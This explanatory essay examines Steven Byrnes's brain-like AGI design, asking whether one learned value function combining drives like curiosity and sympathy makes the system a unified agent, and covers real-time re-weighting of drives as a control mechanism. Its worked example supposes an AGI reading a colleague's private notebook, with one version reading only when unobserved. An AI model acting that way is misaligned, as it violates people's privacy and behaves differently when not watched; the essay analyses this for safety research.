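# Whether a single learned value function makes brain-like AGI a unified agent despite many innate drives

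## The proposed design and the question it raises

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, that would learn and make decisions by the same principles as the human brain. People have many innate drives, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and sympathy, and a machine that worked on the same principles would probably have several too. In Steven Byrnes's proposed design, all the drives feed a single learned evaluator, which scores every plan the machine considers. It is not obvious whether this makes the machine one agent or leaves it a set of competing drives that only share a scoring system. The answer also bears on how the machine would treat a proposed change to its own drives.

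Byrnes trained as a physicist and now works on AI safety as a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute. He published his introductory series of posts in 2022 and revised it in 2026. In the announcement of the revision, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he says that how to use such an algorithm safely is an open technical problem. He guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it might take more or less time. He also insists that brain-like AGI is a different class of algorithm from large language models, which he thinks get most of their ability from imitation.

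Few other people work on this. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, whose writer shares much of Byrnes's outlook, names Beren Millidge as another researcher who has tried to connect this view of the brain to AI safety. It also finds substantial overlap with the route to AGI that the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has proposed. But the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and says that it has little to offer AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like architecture, as many AI researchers believe.

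### The parts of the design

"Reward" and "value function" are terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Reward is a number that reflects how well things have just gone. A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will go, given the current situation or the plan under consideration. The other terms are easiest to learn from an example Byrnes uses, in which someone sitting downstairs feels cold, thinks of a sweater, and goes upstairs to get it.

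An innate drive is a built-in rule that makes some events rewarding and others aversive, so nobody has to learn that being cold is bad. Byrnes places such rules in the steering subsystem, which in people consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two Subsystems* (revised January 2026), the third post of his series, he compares the subsystem's contents to the dull, specific code in tax software that attaches a particular form for certain states. One rule produces goosebumps when a person is cold. Another makes an undernourished person feel hungry and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. The steering subsystem issues the reward signal when an event triggers a drive.

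A person learns about sweaters, drawers and stairs over a lifetime, and that knowledge sits in the learning subsystem. This subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and other regions, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of the brain. Its output starts out more or less random and becomes useful through experience. Byrnes counts most evolutionary psychologists among the opponents of this claim, since they hold that evolution built a good deal of specific content into the cortex. One part of the learning subsystem, the Thought Generator, proposes thoughts and plans, such as going to get the sweater.

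The steering subsystem has to react to the plan, but nothing in its fixed circuits represents a sweater. Evolution could not have wired those circuits to the right neurons in advance, because which neurons come to represent sweaters depends on the individual's history. Byrnes solves this with Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors that each translate the current thought into one quantity the steering subsystem can use. One might predict goosebumps, another tears, another a sweet taste. One of them, the value function, estimates how good the thought is, all things considered. The question is whether this single learned evaluator makes the agent unified.

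It estimates valence, a single positive or negative score that determines whether the current thought stays or goes. If the thought of fetching the sweater has positive valence, it persists and the person gets up. If the valence is negative, the Thought Generator replaces the thought with another. In the introduction to his *Valence* series (2023), Byrnes compares this to how a bacterium swims in one direction while conditions improve and turns at random when they get worse. Valence in his sense is different from pleasure. The walk upstairs may be a nuisance, but the thought still has positive valence because it includes the warm sweater at the end.

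During the walk, the person is not yet warm, so the steering subsystem has little evidence of its own and mostly uses the evaluator's estimate unchanged. Once the sweater is on, the steering subsystem detects the warmth through its own sensory circuits and issues a reward, which corrects the estimate for next time. It can also override the estimate immediately, as it would if the person stubbed a toe on the stairs.

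In an AGI, programmers' code would take the place of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it need not resemble anything in an animal. Byrnes mentions drives to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. The learning algorithm could stay the same while the drives changed, much as one algorithm can get very good at chess or Go depending on the reward it receives.

Byrnes rejects the idea that the brain's two subsystems are reason and instinct in conflict. In his account, a goal like getting out of debt is learned and explicit, and no innate drive is specifically about debt, but the motivation to pursue it still comes directly or indirectly from innate drives. He says the same of compassion and justice. Neither subsystem could act as an agent by itself, because the steering subsystem has no model of the world and no goals for the future, and the learning subsystem cannot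 sustain a thought without positive valence. So if the machine contains several agents, the division between them is not the one between the two subsystems.

### Drives as inputs, drives as parties

Even the drives, which are more likely candidates for separate agents, are only inputs in Byrnes's picture. The sympathy drive, for example, has no plans. It is a rule that affects a signal, and the evaluator learns from a signal that already combines all the drives. His main reason for combining them is practical. A person torn between the couch and the gym ends up choosing one, so something has to weigh all the considerations together. A single signal would do that, and he has not come across another solution that makes sense to him.

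Work outside AI safety offers some support for this. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Valence* (2023), reports that theorists increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and other animals. But Carruthers and Byrnes agree only loosely. By valence, Carruthers means the pleasant or unpleasant side of desires, emotions and moods, which Byrnes explicitly distinguishes from valence. Carruthers also limits the claim to intuitive decisions, while Byrnes's valence governs deliberate planning as well, including the steps of an algebra problem.

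In the rival picture, drives compete or bargain with one another. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement) models the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy. It then has to explain how such a collection behaves coherently, since many ways of aggregating several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ordering. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog essays, treats drives as "governors", control devices like thermostats, with stronger governors getting more votes on what to do.

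Researchers have also built the rival design in software. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a peer-reviewed paper, compares two kinds of simulated agents that had to keep a set of bodily variables in balance. Some agents were collections of subagents, one for each need, and others pursued all their needs through a single aggregate measure of success. The modular agents satisfied their needs better overall, so a single measure is not the only workable design. Simulations cannot settle whether brains use a single measure.

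Both camps accept that there are many drives and that a body can do only one thing at a time. They disagree about whether each drive has its own learner. On one view, sympathy has a learner that estimates where each plan leads, and those estimates stay intact even when other drives determine the action. On the other view, sympathy is an input to a shared evaluator. It has no separate estimates of a plan's worth, and its past influence remains only in what the evaluator has learned. Byrnes allows that one could view an individual Thought Assessor, such as the one that predicts food, as a small value system in its own right, though he doubts that this is helpful and thinks it misleading in some ways.

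### An AGI and a private notebook

A small invented case makes the difference easier to examine. Suppose an AGI built to Byrnes's design works alongside a human colleague who keeps a private notebook. The AGI has two drives. Its curiosity drive gives positive reward when it learns something new, and its sympathy drive gives negative reward when someone nearby is in distress. It is considering two plans:

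- Read the notebook without asking. Curiosity contributes +5. The colleague then finds out and is upset, and sympathy contributes −8.
- Ask for permission. Curiosity contributes +3 on average, since the colleague will sometimes refuse or show only a few pages. There is no distress, so sympathy contributes nothing.

The numbers are arbitrary, and using them assumes that one scale fits both drives. Timing also matters. In the first plan, the gain comes before the harm, so at the moment of reading, the AGI has collected only the +5.

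A real system would probably get its curiosity and sympathy drives in different ways. Byrnes expects that any brain-like AGI will need something like curiosity, at least early in training, when it knows too little to seek information for a further purpose. A mature system could perhaps do without the drive because it would have learned that finding things out is useful. By contrast, an AGI would have a sympathy drive only if researchers worked out how the human one operates and then persuaded developers to include it. General intelligence evidently does not depend on the full set of human social instincts, since high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and yet understand the world and themselves. The code for a sympathy drive would contain some rule simpler than the dictionary concept of sympathy, one that tends to make other people's suffering aversive.

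### What "one agent" could mean

To call this AGI a unified agent is to make at least one of three claims. The division is this reference's own, not Byrnes's.

1. One signal settles each choice. When the AGI considers reading the notebook, a single score determines whether the plan survives, with no vote or bargain between curiosity and sympathy.
2. Its choices follow one consistent ranking across times and moods. If it prefers asking to reading on Monday, it also does so on Friday, and when it is bored, as long as the facts are the same.
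3. It takes one stable attitude to changes in its own aims. Offered an edit that would delete its sympathy drive, it would give the same answer whenever the offer came and whichever drive happened to be active.

Byrnes's design supplies the single signal by construction, but that doesn't guarantee that the AGI's choices fit one ranking, because in his account valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions. A person with mixed feelings about the gym may find going appealing when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and unappealing when they think of the noise and the smell. The same signal assigns both valences, yet going to the gym has no fixed place in the person's ranking. The AGI could likewise think of the notebook as a source of new facts or as something its colleague wants to keep private.

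An agent can also rank its options consistently without having a stable attitude to its own aims. A conventional chess program can score every position with one function and choose the same move whenever a position recurs. It has no attitude to an engineer who rewrites that function, because it can score only chess positions. A brain-like AGI could have such an attitude, because it could think about its own drives and score those thoughts like any others. But its score for a change to its drives might depend on how it happened to be thinking about the change, as it does with the gym.

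Choices can also be consistent without a single evaluator. A committee with a fixed voting rule can rank every option the same way each time it meets if its members' preferences happen to fit together. An observer who saw only the AGI's steady choices about the notebook could not tell whether they came from one evaluator or from a well-matched set of separate learners.

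## How many drives become one score for a plan

Suppose the colleague has gone to lunch and left the notebook on the desk. The AGI looks at it, and the Thought Generator produces the thought "I'll read it now". What the AGI sees and knows limits which thoughts are possible. For example, it couldn't think that it was looking at the notebook if the desk were empty. Many thoughts are still possible within those limits, and past learning makes some more likely than others.

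The steering subsystem can't interpret this thought directly, so the Thought Assessors turn it into what Byrnes calls a scorecard, a list of predicted quantities in a fixed format. One entry might predict a lot of new information, and another distress in someone nearby. These predictions depend only on the thought, so they are available before the AGI acts. The steering subsystem applies a fixed rule to the scorecard and any input from its own sensors to produce a valence. If the valence is clearly positive, the thought starts to control the AGI's actions and brings up further thoughts, such as which page to open first. If it is clearly negative, the AGI drops the thought.

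The AGI considers its two plans in turn. Byrnes argues that a thought like going to the café involves activity in nearly every part of the cortex, and that going to the gym would need a different pattern in the same neurons, so nobody can think both at once. He imagines a fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork in the kelp, it briefly thinks of turning right towards the reef where it feeds. If that thought gets a lower valence, the old one comes back and the fish swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. He also cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, which suggest that they imagine one route and then the other.

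Some competition happens in parallel, but earlier, between fragments of activity that might become a full thought. In both cases thoughts compete, and drives such as curiosity and sympathy only affect the score of whichever thought the AGI is having.

### The guess and the override

One entry on the scorecard, the value function's output, is a guess at the valence itself. The steering subsystem often just copies this guess, as on the walk upstairs to get the sweater, but it substitutes its own value when it has better information.

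That information can come from its own sensors, as with the stubbed toe on the stairs, or from other entries on the scorecard. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes discusses rats that, when short of salt, acted as if they knew salt water would be especially satisfying, although they had never drunk it in that state. On his account, their valence guess was still negative, but another Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt. Because an innate rule makes that taste attractive to an animal that lacks salt, the steering subsystem replaced the negative guess with a positive valence.

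Byrnes doubts that the choice between copying and overriding is all or nothing. The steering subsystem might take a weighted average of the guess and its own calculation. It can also treat entries differently, for example by copying the valence guess while overriding the prediction of goosebumps. Either way, a single valence determines what happens to the thought, but the learned evaluator does not always set that valence.

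Philosophers disagree about whether valence is a kind of command ("more of this!") or a representation of how good or bad something is, and Carruthers prefers the second theory. Byrnes's design seems to include both. The guess is an estimate and can be wrong, whereas the final valence works more like a command, because the Thought Generator keeps or drops a thought depending on it.

### Adding up the drives

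The rule that combines the drives could be very simple. Byrnes suggests that a weighted average might do, and a weighted sum ranks plans in the same way:

V = Σ wᵢVᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the amount that the plan should contribute through drive i, and wᵢ is the weight on that drive. If curiosity and sympathy both have a weight of 1, the notebook plans come out as follows:

- Read without asking: 5 − 8 = −3
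- Ask for permission: 3 + 0 = +3

The AGI drops the thought of reading. When it thinks of asking, it keeps that thought and goes to find its colleague.

The result depends on the weight given to sympathy. If that weight is w, reading scores 5 − 8w, which beats asking only when w is below 0.25. But reading's score, and so its valence, stays positive until w reaches 0.625. Between those two values, asking is the better plan, but an AGI that thought of reading first could open the notebook before it thought of asking. A single score lets the AGI rank the plans but doesn't guarantee that it will compare them.

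*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a 2021 post by Byrnes, gives two reasons for combining the drives into a single number. First, the system has to compare options, such as the couch and the gym. Second, it has to learn which thoughts are worth having, because there are far too many to evaluate them all. It learns this by making a thought more or less likely to come up, and a likelihood is a single quantity. Byrnes suspects that even a bacterium may have to merge food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing, though he calls this speculation.

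A reader of the post pointed out that comparing plans requires only an ordering. An AGI could follow the rule "minimise distress, and use curiosity only to break ties", which ranks every plan without any weights. No weighted sum reproduces that rule in general, because with any finite weight on sympathy, a large enough discovery would outweigh a small enough upset. Byrnes accepted the correction and replied that he should have said he knew of no practical scheme fundamentally different from a single number. An ordering also leaves the learning step without information about how much better one plan did than another.

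### Dividing effort between drives

Byrnes argues that a system with one score can still pursue several things, rather than only whatever raises the score fastest, because the reward can have diminishing returns. If his own reward were log(eating) + log(social status), he says, he would almost certainly end up spending time on each.

To see why, suppose a system has ten hours to divide between eating and status, and eating has twice the weight. If it eats for x hours, its total is

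2 ln x + ln(10 − x)

The total is highest when a little more time on either activity would add the same amount, so 2/x = 1/(10 − x). This gives x = 20/3, so the system spends about 6.7 hours eating and 3.3 hours on status. Without the logarithms, the total would be 2x + (10 − x), or 10 + x, so the system would eat for all ten hours.

The worry that a system will obsess over one drive is correct for some reward functions, and designers who leave out diminishing returns could produce such a system. If each drive's reward is its weight times the logarithm of the time spent on it, each drive gets a share of the time equal to its share of the total weight. Even a drive with a small weight gets some time, because the logarithm falls without limit as the time approaches zero. Real drives need not follow a logarithm, which never stops rising, whereas a person who is warm enough gets nothing from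 a second sweater.

In this example, returns diminish separately for each drive. Eating yields less with each hour, and so does status, but the system still simply adds the two.

### A separate estimate for each drive

An evaluator with only one output could do all of this, but in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes proposes that the learning system should receive each drive's reward separately and learn to predict each one. He repeats the idea in his current series, saying that a brain-like AGI should have a valence Thought Assessor for each drive's contribution. The system adds up the separate estimates to compare plans, and the process that makes thoughts more or less likely to come up still uses the total.

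Byrnes says this split alone doesn't change what the system does, but it lets people inspect the parts of the score. They can't tell from a total of −3 whether sympathy contributed, but they can from separate scores of +5 and −8. The breakdown would be available even for a plan far removed from anything that triggers a drive, such as a habit of thought that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proofs, which help with debugging code. Byrnes expects the split to add a few percent to the computation, since a neural network with 20 value outputs is hardly bigger than a network with one. A few months after writing the post, he added that he now thought the brain does more or less the same thing.

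The claim that the split changes nothing depends on a short piece of algebra. In textbook reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the expected sum of all future rewards. Each step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If rᵢ(t) is the reward from drive i at step t, then the value for that drive is

Vᵢ = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)]

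where E means the expected value. The total reward at each step is Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(t), so the single evaluator's value is

V = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ

This only changes the order of addition. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so under these conditions the separate estimates add up exactly to the single one.

All the estimates have to assume the same policy, or rule for what the AGI will do in each situation. If the curiosity estimate assumed that the AGI would read the notebook (+5) and the sympathy estimate assumed that it would ask (0), they would add up to 5, but neither plan is worth 5. The estimates in Byrnes's proposal all concern what the whole AGI will do, so having a separate estimate for sympathy doesn't make sympathy a separate agent with its own plan.

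The estimates also have to share a discount factor. Suppose the colleague finds out a day after the AGI reads the notebook, and getting permission also takes a day. If both drives use γ = 0.9 per day, reading is worth 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 and asking is worth 2.7. If sympathy uses 0.5 instead, reading is worth 5 − 4 = +1 and asking is still worth 2.7. A single evaluator with one discount factor could not produce both of these last figures, because the first requires γ = 0.5 and the second requires γ = 0.9.

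Byrnes doubts that brains compute this sum. In his preferred model, the value function predicts only the next override, whenever it comes. Separate assessors' estimates are then certain to add up to the single evaluator's estimate only if every drive's overrides come at the same moments, and in the notebook case they don't. A single evaluator would predict the +5 that comes with reading, while separate assessors would predict +5 for curiosity and −8 for sympathy, for a total of −3. So under Byrnes's own model, the split could change what the AGI does. The single evaluator might still reject the plan if the AGI explicitly thought ahead to its colleague's reaction. Byrnes uses this kind of thinking ahead to explain why he wouldn't eat a jelly bean if he knew that a monster would bite his arm off the next day.

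The result also fails if the drives are combined by a non-linear rule. Byrnes considers taking the minimum, under which the AGI would do something only if every drive endorsed it. In the notebook case, sympathy's contribution is never above zero and curiosity's is never below zero, so sympathy alone would determine the score. The rule's effect thus depends on where designers set each drive's zero point.

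The score also depends on when the minimum is taken: each day, or after adding up each drive's rewards over the whole plan. If a two-day plan yields 4 for eating on Monday and 4 for status on Tuesday, then without discounting, separate assessors predict 4 for each drive, and the minimum is 4. But a single evaluator trained on each day's minimum would learn that the plan is worth nothing, because on each day one drive gets nothing.

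The system may not even finish the plan. On Tuesday morning, the rest of the plan is worth 0 for eating and 4 for status, so its minimum is 0, and an alternative worth 1 for each drive scores higher. If the system switches, it ends up with 5 for eating and 1 for status, a minimum of 1 instead of the 4 it would have had by finishing the plan. Under addition, the rest of the plan would score 4 and the alternative 2, so the system would continue. Designers who noticed this problem could fix it by making the rule count what each drive has already received.

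### Changing the weights

Separate estimates matter most when someone changes the weights. Suppose the programmers cut the weight on sympathy from 1 to 0.2. Reading the notebook now scores 5 − 1.6 = +3.4, which beats asking. The AGI's preference reverses the next time it considers the two plans, without any new experience. Byrnes calls this real-time steering. An evaluator that had stored only the total of −3 couldn't recalculate the score, because that total could also have come from 1 − 4.

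With a single stored value, a change in the reward takes time to have its full effect. Byrnes imagines that an alien removes a person's desire to be admired. The person still gets laughs but no longer finds them satisfying, so after a while they stop joking. They take longer to give up watching football, a habit they formed only because it helped them fit in with friends. A reader objected that an agent with a model of the world would adapt at once, since it could foresee that approval was no longer rewarding. That seems right for plans the agent thinks through as far as the final reward. But Byrnes's football fan has never consciously connected football with fitting in, so nothing would prompt them to think that far ahead.

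With separate estimates, a change in the weights affects long-term aims immediately, because an aim is a thought that gets a score like any other. Byrnes compares this to how someone who feels very sick finds it unpleasant to eat cake and, to a lesser degree, to plan to eat it or even think about it in the abstract. In the same way, tiredness, sadness or anger can temporarily remove the appeal of a person's most deeply rooted goals, which can change how they rank plans.

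Experiments on rats suggest that this works for some rewards and not for others. The salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour at once. But in the other experiment that Byrnes discusses in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, thirsty rats acted as if they had no idea that sugar water would be especially satisfying, unless they had already drunk it when thirsty. This may be because new weights can act only on predictions the animal has already learned. A rat that has never quenched its thirst with sugar water may have no prediction of that effect to re-weight.

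Habits would also lag behind the new weights. If someone with separate estimates stopped caring about admiration, jokes would still occur to them, and they might occasionally make one without thinking. But as soon as they considered making a joke, the idea would seem unappealing. Byrnes expects the scheme to help only on the margin, but he thinks it could probably be an effective part of an AGI control system even if habits lag, because an AGI is mainly dangerous when it is coming up with clever new plans, which would almost certainly involve the value function. He offers no test of this. He compares the weights to a car's steering wheel, which has to work instantly. A driver can see where the car is going, but it is much harder to tell what an AGI is trying to do. He admits he has no good plan for using the feature.

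The new scores are also only approximate at first. Readers of the 2021 post told Byrnes about successor features, a machine-learning technique that also applies new weights to predictions a system has already learned. Such predictions depend on the system behaving as it did when it learned them, and new weights change its behaviour. For example, the +3 for asking was based on the AGI leaving the notebook alone if the colleague refused. With the weight on sympathy down to 0.2, the AGI might read it anyway. Its estimates for both drives would then be wrong until it learned from the results.

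## How learning turns conflicting rewards into one value

A new AGI doesn't know that reading the notebook is worth −3. It has to learn this from two rewards that have opposite signs and arrive at different times. The standard method in reinforcement learning is temporal-difference (TD) learning, and Byrnes thinks the brain uses something similar. The system corrects its estimate each time it moves from one situation to the next:

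V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward received between them. V(s) is the estimate of how well things will go from s onwards, and the arrow means that the expression on its right replaces the old estimate. As before, γ is the discount factor. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next situation, minus the old estimate for the current one. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that error that the system corrects in each update.

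*Classical Conditioning IV* (2022), a set of Princeton University lecture slides, equates the learning rate with a forgetting rate, since a system that gives more weight to new evidence keeps less of what it learned earlier. If the learning rate, α, is 0.5, each new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the latest evidence.

The slides start from an older rule, Rescorla-Wagner learning, which also uses prediction errors but has no term for the value of the next situation. Under that rule, the estimate for reading the notebook would climb to +5, because nobody is upset yet while the AGI reads. Adding that term helps explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal that already associates a bell with food starts to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even though the light has never come with food. In the same way, reading can get a negative value from the distress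 that follows it.

### Four readings of the notebook

Suppose that reading always leads to distress and that nothing good or bad happens after that. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, so that distress counts just as much when it comes later. The AGI's estimates for reading and for distress both start at zero. It updates the first when it reads and the second when the colleague finds out.

On the first occasion, reading brings +5 and the AGI expects nothing bad to follow, so its estimate for reading becomes 0 + 0.5(5 + 0 − 0) = 2.5. Then the colleague gets upset, and the estimate for distress falls to −4. The next time the AGI reads, the update includes that −4, and the estimate for reading becomes 2.5 + 0.5(5 − 4 − 2.5) = 1.75. Further readings continue the pattern:

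| Readings so far | Value of reading | Value of distress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1.75 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −7 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −7.5 |
| Limit | −3 | −8 |

After n readings, the value of reading is −3 + (8n + 3)/2ⁿ. As n grows, the fraction approaches zero, so the value approaches −3, the sum of the two rewards.

The AGI has only one estimate for reading, though an observer might say that temptation won four times before conscience prevailed. The curiosity reward affected this estimate immediately. The penalty took longer because it reached this estimate only through the estimate for distress, which was not negative enough at first.

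The value of reading would probably never fall to −3. Once it is negative, the AGI drops the thought of reading, and if it stops reading, it gets no more corrections. It might stop sooner if it had tried asking for permission. One attempt at asking, worth 3, would give that plan a value of 1.5, so the AGI would switch to asking after the third reading. It would also learn faster if it replayed each episode in reverse and updated the value of distress first. The value of reading would then be 0.5 after one episode and −0.25 after two.

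A value estimate that updates slowly can't explain every inner conflict. A smoker who has wanted to quit for twenty years has had plenty of time to learn what smoking does to them, so the conflict must have another source, perhaps among the desires the smoker has learned.

The textbook rule also seems too slow for human planning, because a correction moves back only one step per attempt. Byrnes calculates that if each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a person would need about 10 million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. He proposes that people learn faster because some concepts stay active for a long time. The thought of getting lunch, for example, is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so a single lunch may be enough to learn from. Likewise, if the AGI thought of the whole notebook episode as going behind its colleague's back, it could learn a lot from the first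 upset.

In Byrnes's preferred model, the evaluator predicts only the next override, but the later distress can still lower the value of reading if the AGI's thoughts of reading lead to thoughts of the distress. According to *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, when one thought often leads immediately to another, the valence of the first moves towards that of the second, however far apart the events themselves are.

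Byrnes applies this to the person with mixed feelings about the gym. If they keep switching between thinking about the New Year's resolution and thinking about the noise, he expects the resolution to become a little less motivating and the noise a little less unpleasant. Suppose the AGI likewise switches between thinking of the notebook as a source of facts, valued at +5, and as something private, valued at −8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no new reward, one switch lowers the +5 to +3.7, and switching back raises the −8 to −6.83.

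### Which thought gets the credit

The TD formula assumes that distress follows directly from reading. In an office, a day of other thoughts may come between them, and the AGI has to work out what caused the −8, which is the problem of credit assignment. Byrnes's first approximation is "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." He thinks the learning algorithm does this by default. A Thought Assessor takes the current thought as input, so correcting the Assessor's error changes the value it assigns to that thought.

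The rule can easily assign credit or blame to the wrong thing. If the AGI is thinking about a spreadsheet when its colleague gets upset, the spreadsheet may get some of the blame. Byrnes says that someone who unexpectedly wins a prize might credit their hard work or their lucky underwear.

Timing therefore matters. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. His attention has to move to the punch before the learning step happens, or he will expect back pain whenever he thinks about the show. He believes the brain mostly gets the order right, though it may form a slight false association. It would help the AGI if the colleague said at once what was wrong, since that would bring the notebook to mind.

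The brain's wiring also limits which concepts can get credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the assessor that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not sights or sounds. Such limits can speed up learning by excluding unlikely causes.

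Nausea also has unusual timing, because it makes an animal dislike what it tasted a few hours earlier, roughly how long a toxic food takes to cause sickness. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons representing tastes stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, and he proposes that these neurons get the credit even if the animal is now thinking about something else. An AGI's designers could perhaps use a similar marker for acts whose effects on other people usually take a day to appear.

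The first cue to predict a reward well also has an advantage over later ones. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the error is the reward minus the combined predictions of all the cues present. Once one cue predicts the reward accurately, no error remains, so a second cue gains no value. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Later the child finds out that certain brain signals predict them equally well, but this discovery alone doesn't make the child want those signals.

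The same thing could happen with the notebook. Suppose the AGI blames this particular notebook for the distress, and only later forms the broader concept of things people want to keep private. The narrower concept already accounts for the −8, so the broader one gets no blame. The AGI would leave this notebook alone but still see nothing wrong with reading another colleague's diary. An AGI with the same drives that formed the broader concept first might avoid both.

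Finally, the AGI may have some influence over what gets the credit for a reward. People can't choose this directly, just as they can't cry at will, but Byrnes can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks someone who hates a thing and wants to like it could probably manage it, though not easily, by thinking the right thoughts at the right time.

### The demon in the parable

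Byrnes describes the same arrangement as a parable in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. An agent makes all its decisions according to its desires, but it starts with none. A demon inside its head can observe the reward signal and how well the agent thinks it is fulfilling its desires, and it edits those desires until they match the reward. If the agent gives some outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon reduces the desire.

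The demon doesn't understand the world, where the reward comes from, or what any of the desires mean. It follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting whatever the agent is thinking about when there is a mismatch. The agent can make some adjustments itself by imagining a plan and noticing that its estimates disagree, but only the demon can systematically direct the agent's desires towards particular things in the world.

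In the notebook case, a single demon makes edits in response to the combined reward. Curiosity and sympathy don't have separate demons that could bargain with each other. The two parties in the parable are the agent and the process that edits it.

A single demon doesn't guarantee consistent desires. It changes the values of the agent's concepts even though the agent hasn't worked out how they all relate to one another, so the agent can end up with mixed feelings like those about the gym. Byrnes calls this an inevitable part of the approach. He thinks such inconsistencies could gradually decrease but aren't certain to.

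### What credit assignment leaves to other steps

In this design, the steering subsystem determines how much curiosity counts against a given amount of distress. Through credit assignment, the AGI can learn that reading upsets its colleague, but nothing in the office will teach it that one upset outweighs one interesting discovery.

Byrnes makes a similar point about animals that have to divide their time between finding food and finding a mate. An animal's surroundings don't show whether it has the balance right until generations later, so evolution has to build an approximate answer into the steering subsystem. Programmers would have to do the same for an AGI, and its learning would not correct a bad choice.

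Credit assignment determines which concepts acquire the resulting value. Two AGIs could have the same drives and the same experience of the notebook, but one attaches the −8 to reading private notes and the other to being found out. They behave identically as long as the colleague is likely to notice. If the colleague goes away for a month, the first AGI leaves the notebook alone and the second reads it.

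Designers who wanted an AGI to respect privacy would say that the second AGI had blamed the wrong thing. Judged by its drives, though, it learned the more accurate lesson, because secret reading earns +5 and upsets nobody. As long as nobody finds out, its rewards will never correct it. The first AGI won't be corrected either, because it never reads in secret and so never discovers that this would upset nobody. Both machines have the same drives and exchange rate, so these can't explain the difference in behaviour.

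The AGI then chooses what to do by comparing plans. *Re SMTM*, Byrnes's reply to *The Mind in the Wheel*, uses the example of a slightly hungry person at home who could go out for a meal or watch television. Each plan has advantages and disadvantages. Slight hunger adds a little to the value of going out, but the wish to save energy counts against it, so the person stays in. The essays in *The Mind in the Wheel* suggest instead that there may be a threshold below which a drive's vote doesn't count. Byrnes sees no need for the threshold, because comparing the plans already explains why the person stays in.

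This comparison uses whatever values the AGI has learned for its plans. An AGI could have a sensible exchange rate and compare its plans correctly, but still choose badly because it had blamed the wrong concept for an earlier upset.

### What a drive lacks

Byrnes doesn't treat a drive as an agent, mainly because learning, foresight and the comparison of plans all take place in parts of the system that the drives share. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* describes innate drives as "little machines built by the genome". A drive to avoid pain, for example, is a circuit that detects certain signals from the body and responds with negative valence. As a result, the person gradually comes to want to avoid pain.

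Such a circuit can be simple. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes discusses a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus that become more active in response to a hormone from an empty stomach, and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from fat cells. Their outputs affect such things as pain tolerance, heat production and the motivation to eat. These neurons can do their job without the memory and model of the world that a person uses to find a restaurant.

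Byrnes also points out that he sometimes avoids drinking water so that he won't need to pee later. If each drive voted for actions that would reduce its own error signal, the drive to pee ought to be inactive at that moment, because his bladder isn't full. The choice requires foresight, which the drive lacks. On his account, the shared evaluator has learned from past discomfort that needing to pee is unpleasant, so it gives a low score in advance to a plan that leads there. He adds that people know many things unconnected to any particular drive, such as how to spell words.

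Someone who favours competing drives could reply that the drive to pee might respond to a predicted full bladder. This is reasonable, but the drive would then need access to a model of the world and a way to judge plans by their later effects, which amounts to giving it its own learner. Byrnes allows that he may have misunderstood this part of the theory. He also admits he is reluctant to give up his own model, which he thinks fits a wide range of evidence, for one he finds vague. His case therefore depends partly on a judgement about which theory explains more.

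The argument that innate drives can't plan is weaker against *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, where the subagents have goals. Goals consist of learned concepts, so the argument doesn't rule out that a set of learned desires could behave like an agent.

### Unfamiliar situations

A drive has no foresight, so it gives the AGI no warning of a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. The sympathy drive responds when someone is upset, or when a Thought Assessor trained on earlier cases predicts distress. In a new situation, the AGI has to rely on the concepts it already has and the values it has learned for them.

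Byrnes argues that nobody can like or dislike something they have no concept of. A reader suggested that a cat lover must already like a breed they have never encountered, since they would enjoy meeting one. Byrnes replied that the cat lover would like the breed if they thought of it, which is different from liking it now. People don't normally say, for example, that they liked their boyfriend before they knew he existed.

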